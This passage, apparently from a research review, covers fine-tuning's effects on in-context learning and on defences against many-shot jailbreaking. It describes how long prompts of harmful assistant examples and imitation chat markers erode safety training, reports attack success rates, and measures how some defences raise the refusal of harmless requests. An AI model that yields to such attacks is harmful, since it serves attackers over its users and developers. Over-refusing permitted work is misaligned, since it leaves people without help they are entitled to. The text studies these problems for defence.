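| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg |
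| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg |

The model had memorised six of the eight pairs. For those six, it followed the prompt twice, gave the memorised city twice and gave a city from neither source twice. *Kjee* and *Kxxh* look like failed attempts to copy an unfamiliar word, so memorisation overriding the context explains only part of the change.

The memorised city also became more probable when the final answer didn't change. After the contradiction about Liz, the probability of *London* rose from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 90 million. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The fine-tuned model nearly always followed the prompt when the contradictory city was Toronto, and adding a sentence about the weather made the memorised answers much less likely.

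Bryan Chan and colleagues present the experiment as showing that the choice of fine-tuning prompts can elicit either in-context or in-weights learning (IWL). The experiment supports this only for IWL, because they used a single set of prompts, all of which required it. They also tested only the eight names from that set, so the experiment is a version of the Flip test and can't show whether the model became worse at using a prompt about someone new.

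### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

If zero-shot training weakens ICL, one response is to put solved examples in the training prompts. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on many tasks at once, using prompts that each contained several solved examples of a task followed by a new input. The resulting model learned unfamiliar tasks from examples better than a model fine-tuned on the same tasks without examples.

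In 2023, Wei, Hou and colleagues introduced symbol tuning, a fine-tuning method that pushes models to use the examples in their prompts. They replaced meaningful labels such as *positive* and *negative* with arbitrary ones such as *foo* and *bar* and removed the instructions, so the model could learn what a label meant only from the examples. The models became better at new tasks of this kind and at following examples whose labels contradicted their usual meaning. The method resembles the Omniglot experiments in which characters had several possible labels, except that the language models had already acquired ICL in pretraining.

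Both methods train on many tasks, while later work has examined less varied training. Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models only for translation and found that including examples in the training prompts preserved the ICL ability that fine-tuning without examples often removes. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025), Goyal, Baek and colleagues report that instruction tuning first increased and then reduced models' reliance on context that contradicted their stored knowledge. Anand and colleagues used random embeddings during fine-tuning, a method called probabilistic temporary forgetting, for the narrower purpose of helping models handle unfamiliar tokens.

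### Choosing the examples

A developer with only one task can't encourage ICL by adding tasks, but can still choose which examples accompany each training input. Malu and colleagues, who designed the probes for ICL, IWL and blind copying, studied this choice in *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*.

They want a model that uses a closely related example when the prompt has one and otherwise answers from its weights. Users could then correct the model by adding examples, without retraining it. They compared the original model with four ways of fine-tuning it:

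- Zero-context training uses no examples.
- Random-context training draws the examples at random.
- Similar-context training uses the examples most similar to the input.
- Contrastive training mixes these. With the default settings, half of the prompts have random examples, a quarter have only similar ones, and a quarter have one similar example among random ones. About a tenth of the training inputs also get a paraphrase of themselves as an example, with the correct output attached.

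In their main experiments, Malu and colleagues trained four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They used 50,000 sentence pairs per language, with up to five examples in each prompt. They tested every combination of model and language on 1,012 general sentences and on 500 from a specialised field, such as medicine or law, for a total of 32 settings. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality, and grouped the test inputs by their similarity to the closest example in the prompt.

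Zero-context training improved translation when the closest example had low or medium similarity to the input. When the closest example was highly similar, the models trained this way did worse than the original ones in almost all of the 32 settings, and random-context training did even worse. Similar-context training did worst of the four methods when no example was similar, and usually did worse than the original model even with a highly similar example. Contrastive training was among the best at every level of similarity.

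Training with random examples harms ICL more than training with no examples. A random example hardly ever helps to translate the target sentence, so the model learns to ignore whatever comes before the query. In zero-context training, there are no examples to ignore. ICL and IWL were measured separately, and with random examples the ICL score fell steadily during training while the IWL score rose.

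Training only on similar examples produces the opposite fault, in which the model copies from an example instead of translating the query. In one test, the query was a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report, and one of the five examples was about a fire in an Iraqi prison. The Llama 1B model trained on similar examples returned the Tamil translation of the prison sentence word for word. The contrastive model translated the query but mistranslated the study group as journalists.

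### How the mixture could work

Malu and colleagues explain these outcomes with a small mathematical model. Its output is a weighted average of a stored answer, the labels of the examples and the mean of those labels. Before scaling so that the weights add up to one, they are:

- 1 for the stored answer
- exp(θ₁*s*ᵢ + θ₂) for the label of example *i*, where *s*ᵢ is its similarity to the query
- exp(θ₃Σ*s*ᵢ + θ₂) for the mean label

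Training sets the three numbers θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. If every context is random, a very negative θ₂ works best because it removes the influence of the context. If every context is similar, a very large θ₂ works well, but the model then uses any context, including an irrelevant one. If some contexts are random and others have one close example among random ones, the model does best with a negative θ₂ and a large positive θ₁, so that only a close match can outweigh the stored answer.

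For instance, suppose θ₁ = 20, θ₂ = −10 and θ₃ = 0, and the prompt contains five examples. If one example has a similarity of 0.95 and the other four have 0.1, that one example gets 99.99% of the weight. If all five have a similarity of 0.1, the stored answer gets 99.8%.

The analysis identifies good solutions for each kind of training data but doesn't prove that training a large model leads to them. It also assumes that stored answers are more accurate than the label of a random example but less accurate than the label of a close one. Even a close example would do little to improve the accuracy of a model that had memorised its task almost perfectly.

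### Which parts of the method matter

Malu and colleagues removed parts of the mixture to find out what each contributes. Models trained without the paraphrases did worse when the prompt contained a very close example, and models trained without the naturally similar examples did worse at medium similarity. Varying the proportions between 10% and 50% made little difference, and three paraphrasing models gave similar results.

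The evidence for mixing similar and random examples inside one prompt is weaker. When the researchers used some prompts with only random examples and others with only similar ones, the results matched those of the full method at low and medium similarity. The full method did better at high similarity, but that advantage disappeared when they removed its paraphrases. Their explanation is that the most similar examples in a limited dataset already differ in how similar they are, so these prompts contain some contrast. On the tasks tested, a developer could probably get most of the benefit from varying similarity between prompts and adding some paraphrases.

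The paraphrases also make the comparison at high similarity less fair. Some test prompts contain a paraphrase of the query with its correct translation, a format that only contrastive training included. A model can do well on these prompts by finding the paraphrase and copying its translation. That skill is useful if users will submit corrections to nearly identical sentences, but it doesn't require adapting an example.

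A second task, writing SQL database queries, is more demanding in this respect because copying an example exactly would give the wrong query. The generated examples have different constants from the target. For instance, a question about molecule TR183 comes with an example about molecule KAC16. Contrastive training again did best at every level of similarity across eleven databases. It was also competitive or better at turning Spanish, German and French requests into structured commands. On an artificial sequence task, however, similar-context training did better at low and medium similarity.

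A developer could combine the contrastive method, which changes the prompts, with Lee and colleagues' method, which changes which weights are trained. Malu and colleagues trained the query, key and value matrices together in their main experiments. Freezing the query and key matrices might further protect the matching procedure, or it might prevent the model from learning when to ignore the context.

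### Moving the same information from prompt to weights

A developer who wants a model to know new facts can put them in every prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the same facts in its prompt, then asked it multiple-choice questions that required an inference.

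The largest difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning came from reversals. The training sentences described each fictional celebrity in only one order, for example by naming a woman and then stating that she directed a certain film. In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the matching name from four options. With all the training sentences in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to choose names that had followed descriptions in other training sentences, whatever the question.

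Other datasets showed smaller gaps:

- For comparisons between invented things, such as *femp are more dangerous than glon*, the prompt was better than fine-tuning for reversals, but by less.
- For syllogisms, fine-tuning gave above-chance results and the prompt gave much better ones. Word associations are enough for some syllogisms (*all X are Y, all Y are Z*) but mislead on most.
- In a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, the prompt had a moderate advantage. Fine-tuning alone supported some reversals here, perhaps because related facts provided another route to the answer. Neither method did well on categories about which the model had only one fact.

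Moving information into the weights made it less flexible but removed the need to supply it in every prompt. Facts in long prompts also interfere with one another. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, so the prompt and the fine-tuning data did not contain exactly the same text, though many facts appeared in several documents.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to recover much of the lost flexibility. Before fine-tuning, they had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and draw inferences from each document with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. They then fine-tuned on the original text plus these additions. The fine-tuned model often matched or exceeded ICL on the same questions. The method performs the in-context inferences once, during training, and stores the results in the weights, without making the model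 more likely to use its context.

### What a changed score reveals about the mechanism

After fine-tuning, examples may add less to a model's score because the model already does well without them. To rule this out, researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the same few-shot prompts. Zero-context training lowered translation quality on prompts with a very close example, so it had made the models worse at using examples.

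In Lee and colleagues' theory, even a pretrained model with intact ICL does worse with a few examples than with none. When inputs have *d* entries, the model needs at least *d* − 1 examples to benefit. A low score at one prompt length could therefore come from too few examples rather than from damaged ICL.

Even a real decline in in-context learning can have different causes. In the small model of Malu and colleagues, training on random examples lowers θ₂, so the model ignores its context, but θ₁, which matches examples to the query, can stay intact. In the linear model, full fine-tuning erases the matching itself. Both models would fail a few-shot test, but to recover, the first would only need to give its context more weight, while the second would have to relearn how to match examples to the query.

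Attention could help distinguish these cases. In the first model, a relevant example gets exp(θ₁Δ*s*) times as much attention as an irrelevant one, where Δ*s* is the difference in their similarity to the query. This ratio doesn't depend on θ₂, so it stays high even if the context as a whole gets almost no attention. In the fully fine-tuned linear model, the ratio is 1. Researchers could measure the same ratio in a language model's induction heads before and after fine-tuning. They would also have to switch those heads off to check that the model's answers depend on them.

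A higher few-shot score may reflect only more copying. Changing a detail between the example and the query, as in the SQL task, helps to rule this out. A conflict test like the one on Gemini Nano would be more informative if it separately counted answers from the prompt, from training and from neither, and included people who were absent from the fine-tuning data. If the model followed the prompt for new people and failed only for the memorised ones, its ICL would be intact and the stored answers would be overriding the prompt. If it also produced words like *Kjee* for new people, fine-tuning would have damaged copying itself.

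## Safety tests: resisting harmful prompt examples while keeping the ability to adapt

In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly, and in-context learning (ICL) leads the model to behave the same way despite its safety training. Developers want the model to learn less from these examples but still learn from a glossary, a correction or a set of solved problems. A method that weakens the harmful kind of learning may also weaken the useful kind.

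### How fast harmful examples take effect

To judge a defence, researchers measure how probable a harmful answer becomes as the number of examples grows. They take a fixed harmful answer and calculate its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln *p*, averaged over the answer's tokens. A high NLL means that the model is unlikely to give that answer. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, confirmed an earlier finding that the NLL falls roughly as a power of the number of examples *n*:

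NLL ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*a*)

*C* is the NLL after one example, and *a* sets how quickly further examples lower it. Taking logarithms gives ln NLL = ln *C* − *a* ln *n*, a straight line with intercept ln *C* and slope −*a*. A defence can raise the intercept, flatten the slope, or both.

The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference. In this example, the model starts giving harmful answers when the NLL falls to 1.

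| Model | *C* | *a* | NLL, 1 example | NLL, 16 examples | NLL, 256 examples | Examples until failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| *C* doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 64 |
| *a* halved | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| *a* reduced to zero | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |

If the model fails once the NLL falls to 1, it fails at *n* = *C*^(1/*a*) examples. Doubling *C* delays failure from 16 examples to 64, but each doubling of the examples still cuts the NLL by 29%. Halving *a* instead reduces that cut to 16% and squares the number of examples needed for failure.

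In practice, the difference is less sharp. Any *a* above zero eventually leads to failure, but a high enough *C* would delay it past the longest prompt the model accepts. However, a developer who relies on *C* has to raise it again whenever that limit increases.

The NLL is also only a proxy, because it measures the probability of one prewritten answer. A model with the same NLL could refuse or give a different harmful answer, so researchers also have to check what it writes.

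### What ordinary safety training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a different formula, which treats the model as weighing two explanations of its prompt. Either the examples come from the harmful behaviour or they come from something else. The odds in favour of the harmful behaviour after *n* examples are

odds = (*ρ*⁺/*ρ*⁻) · (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^(*Kn*)

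- *ρ*⁺ and *ρ*⁻ are the priors, the probabilities that the model gives to the two explanations before any examples.
- *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the probabilities of a harmful example under each explanation.
- *K* measures how much the model learns from each example.

The probability of the next harmful answer is an average of *P*⁺ and *P*⁻, weighted by these odds.

Safety training that lowers only the prior has a limited effect under this formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, so they become even after about 10 examples. If safety training makes the starting odds a thousand times smaller, they become even after about 20. If training instead leaves the starting odds unchanged but reduces the effect of each example, so that it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, they become even after about 73.

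Arora and colleagues tested which of these quantities change with training. They trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on one process to suppress the other four. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, so examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed processes back. Larger amounts also lowered the models' probabilities for the suppressed processes themselves. Bigger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

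They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another. This changed more of what the models had learned, but also lowered the probabilities for the process the models were supposed to favour.

Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still made it behave unsafely. It also learned better from examples on the harmless tasks, so ordinary safety training had not reduced ICL in general. The training had mostly increased the number of examples needed to produce unsafe behaviour.

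This interpretation depends on a Bayesian formula that fits no better than the alternatives. Four formulas, including a power law, had nearly the same average error across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models reason in a Bayesian way. The choice of formula affects predictions about long prompts. In the power law, a higher *C* multiplies the number of examples needed to make the model fail, while in the Bayesian formula, a lower prior only adds a fixed number.

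### Fine-tuning against harmful examples

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to change the slope directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples of three kinds:

- Long prompts full of harmful answers or insults, each followed by a final reply in which the assistant refuses or stays polite. Training used only the final reply, so the model did not practise producing the bad ones.
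- Ordinary conversations about science and everyday matters, to preserve normal chat.
- A small number of tasks in which the model continues a number pattern from examples, to preserve ICL.

They combined this with input sanitising. A chat model's input contains special markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. If the company running the model strips these markers from user input, a user can't make invented text look exactly like the assistant's earlier replies. An attacker can still use imitation markers, so half of the harmful training prompts contained them.

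The table shows the percentage of replies rated appropriate after the longest prompts, averaged over two language models acting as judges. These prompts had 48 harmful examples, or 28 for the third set of questions. "Sanitised" means the attack had to use imitation markers.

| Test | Original | Original, sanitised | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
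| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 37% | 99% | 99% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the bad replies, including on questions from two sources not used in training. Sanitising alone did as well on harmful questions but failed on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect sanitising worked partly because a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar markers. A larger model might understand them, and sanitising would then protect it less.

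The fitted lines show how the protection changes with the number of examples. The slopes below appear to be the change in the logarithm of the NLL per doubling of the number of examples, with intercepts in brackets. A negative slope means adding harmful examples makes the harmful answer more probable.

| Test | Original, sanitised | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | −0.022 (0.05) | −0.011 (0.10) | −0.013 (0.10) |
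| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 (0.18) | 0.010 (0.16) | 0.003 (0.21) |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 (0.19) | 0.002 (0.16) | 0.001 (0.18) |
| Insults | −0.013 (0.37) | 0.001 (0.35) | 0.005 (0.37) |

Comparing the two sanitised columns isolates the effect of fine-tuning. For the first two sets of questions, the higher intercept and the flatter slope contribute about equally to the protection at 48 examples. For the third set and the insults, nearly all of the protection comes from the flatter slope.

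This result differs from that of Anil, Durmus and colleagues, who described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024 and found that fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the imitation markers in their training data. They say that without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

Several of the new slopes are slightly positive, so more harmful examples made the harmful answer a little less probable. The model was therefore still responding to its context, and it may have learned to treat a run of harmful answers as a warning.

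However, the slope for questions from the training source stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from this slope that harmful answers would start to appear at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the longest prompt they tested, but well within the context window of current models. They suggest that fine-tuning on longer prompts might solve the problem. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, so only a test at that length would show whether the defence fails there.

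### Effects on harmless learning and conversation

The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless task from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery gave it strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of "evens" and "odds", without explaining the rule. With 1 to 64 examples in the prompt, its accuracy was almost identical to the original model's.

This is good evidence that the defence did not remove ICL altogether, but the test is narrow. The fine-tuning data already included number patterns, so the model had practised something similar. Unlike in the Flip test, the model also had no stored answer that conflicted with the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test whether the model still follows context that contradicts its training, as it needs to when a user corrects an outdated fact.

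The defended model wrongly refused significantly fewer requests than the original on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and it still refused the truly harmful ones at least as often. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

When the judges compared replies side by side after long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned one in only 18% to 23%. When they rated each reply separately, they found the two models' replies equally appropriate. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. It may have picked up the style of its training conversations, in which case more varied data could help, as Ackerman and Panickssery suggest. But the fine-tuning may also have changed how the model uses a long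 conversation, which a two-turn test would not detect.

After a long series of harmful requests and refusals, however, the judges more often preferred the fine-tuned model's replies, because it explained its refusals and tried to help in another way. The original model tended to refuse with a short, standard phrase.

Other ways of changing the model were less selective. Ackerman and Panickssery tried activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's internal activations as it runs, hoping to make the model distinguish the user's text more clearly from its own. Weak steering had no effect on the attack, and strong steering also disrupted normal use of the context. Adding these numbers during fine-tuning did not reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

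Another variant of the fine-tuning also trained the model to predict some of the bad replies inside the harmful prompts, so that it would learn to tell imitation markers from real ones. This variant flattened the slopes further, and the checks on harmless behaviour looked good. But Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because it might teach the model to behave badly, a risk that the scaling law does not measure.

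### A defence that uses in-context learning

A developer can also defend a model without training it. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to the end of every prompt. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, this lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2% on one set of questions. Two training methods for making multi-turn conversations safer, MTSA and MUSE, lowered it only to 28.0% and 25.0%. Neither training method was designed for many-shot prompts, and Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with Ackerman and Panickssery's.

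The added example also had smaller side effects than the two training methods. This table shows results for the same Llama model.

| Defence | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | Long-document score (Loong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 78.1% | 28.4 |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 75.8% | 26.6 |
| One added refusal | 9.2% | 77.8% | 28.0 |

MUSE made the model refuse three times as many harmless requests. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning had no such effect. This suggests that over-refusal depends on the training method and data, and that training a model to resist harmful examples need not cause it.

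The added refusal's position mattered a great deal. At the start of the prompt, it lowered the success rate only to 58.0%, and in the middle to 42.5%. In a standard language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so text placed after the query cannot change the query's representation. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation that the harmful examples shift the model's representation of the query and the added refusal shifts it back. The refusal must act later, when the model produces its answer.

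The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report inconsistent figures for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. They give the success rate without the defence at 32 examples as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, where it rises to 39.5% at 256 examples. With the defence, the rate is no more than 3.5% in both places.

This defence adds an example refusal to the prompt, so it depends on the model's ability to learn from examples. Weakening ICL in general could make the defence less effective.

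### Whether to reduce all in-context learning

If a developer reduced ICL in general, they would not need to predict which patterns users might try to teach. A defence trained on harmful questions and insults may not cover other bad behaviour, whereas a model that learns less from all examples would be harder to steer into any kind of misbehaviour. Its behaviour after a long prompt might also be easier to predict.

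The evidence so far gives little support for this approach. Strong activation steering comes closest to a general reduction in ICL, but it disrupted harmless uses of context along with the attack. Fine-tuning on a single task can also erode ICL, but only by accident, and nobody has shown that it makes a model safer. A model that copies poorly might also be just as vulnerable to the attack. When Şahin and colleagues suppressed induction copying in pretraining, their model still learned tasks whose answers came from its weights. A model that answers a new harmful question also gets much of the content from its weights, and the examples mainly show it how to behave.

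A general reduction in in-context learning makes sense for some products, such as a model that only sorts short customer messages and has little need to learn from a long prompt. But limiting the length of the input is simpler than retraining the model and easier to reverse.

Reducing only the response to harmful patterns has better support. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slopes for harmful answers while accuracy on the harmless task stayed the same. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. A long series of questions about poisons could come from an attacker or from someone preparing training material for a hospital. OR-Bench covers single ambiguous requests, but not long prompts full of them. The results also come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the two new sources of questions tested the same type of misbehaviour as the training data.

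Others might argue that developers should preserve ICL and use other protections, such as sanitising inputs or checking outputs. People use prompts to give a model new instructions, correct its mistakes and define terms that were rare or absent in its training data. Some methods, such as temporary forgetting, aim to strengthen a model's use of context for rare words. Corrections also matter for safety, since a model that repeats a wrong drug dose after being corrected could cause harm.

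The measured side effects do not rule out selective training, but they cover few of the uses at issue here. One accuracy test on strings of digits is weak evidence about corrections or rare terms. A more informative test would fit the same scaling law to harmless examples before and after a defence, using invented words, corrected facts and new instructions that conflict with the model's usual behaviour. The defence would be selective if *a* fell for harmful examples but stayed the same for all of these. If *a* also fell for the corrections, the model would have become less able to adapt to its prompt in general, even if its score on an ordinary ICL task had not changed.

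### What developers report

Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with their models, but none from 2026 appears to give a separate result for many-shot prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection (attempts to redirect the model through outside text), but none on many-shot attacks.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 contains the closest published measurement. Meta applied increasingly strong attacks to its own model and three competitors, ending with an automated attacker that adapted over several turns. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 31.7% of the harmful requests for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 44.6% for Muse Spark and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those conversations had at most five turns, and the attacker changed its approach instead of accumulating examples.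 The figures show that jailbreaks remained a problem, but they do not give *C* or *a* for any of these models.

Adapting a model with harmless instructions can also weaken its safety training. In the Meta AI product, Muse Spark receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Meta found that this prompt reduced unnecessary refusals by making the model more willing to handle specific requests, but it also made attacks more successful. In some cases, the model tried to follow both the product instructions and the safety rules in the prompt, which may have conflicted with the safety policies it had learned in training. Rewriting the prompt lowered the final attack success rate from 63% to 52%, still above the 44.6% for Muse Spark without the product's prompt and safeguards. A defence that recognises only harmful examples would not stop harmless instructions from having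 this effect.

Meta also measured unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2.0% of harmless requests and GPT-5.4 refused 8.3%, although Claude was harder to jailbreak. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused these differences, but it is a further sign that a model can resist jailbreaks without often refusing harmless requests.

### Defences that nobody appears to have tried

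No published defence against many-shot jailbreaking appears to have changed the pretraining data or used clamping. Both would be difficult to apply selectively. Damaging all the parallel structures in a pretraining corpus would weaken the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples. Leaving only the harmful parallels out of the training loss would be more selective but might not help, because the model could learn to continue patterns from the rest of the text and apply that ability to harmful ones.

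To use clamping, the developer would need to know what activations the model should have when it processes a harmful prompt, which is no easier than knowing them for ordinary text. The failed steering experiments also give reason to doubt that clamping would work, although they added numbers to the activations rather than holding them at fixed values.

Freezing some of the weights during safety training would be easier to test. Lee, Sohn and Lee preserved few-shot performance by fine-tuning only the value matrices, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained all the weights. Someone could repeat Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples with the query and key matrices frozen, then compare the slopes for harmful answers, harmless tasks and corrections. If the slopes for harmful answers still flattened, the model could learn to resist without changing how it matches a query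 to its examples. If they stayed steep, resistance would seem to depend on changing where the model attends, and developers would have more reason to check whether such training also weakens learning from harmless examples.
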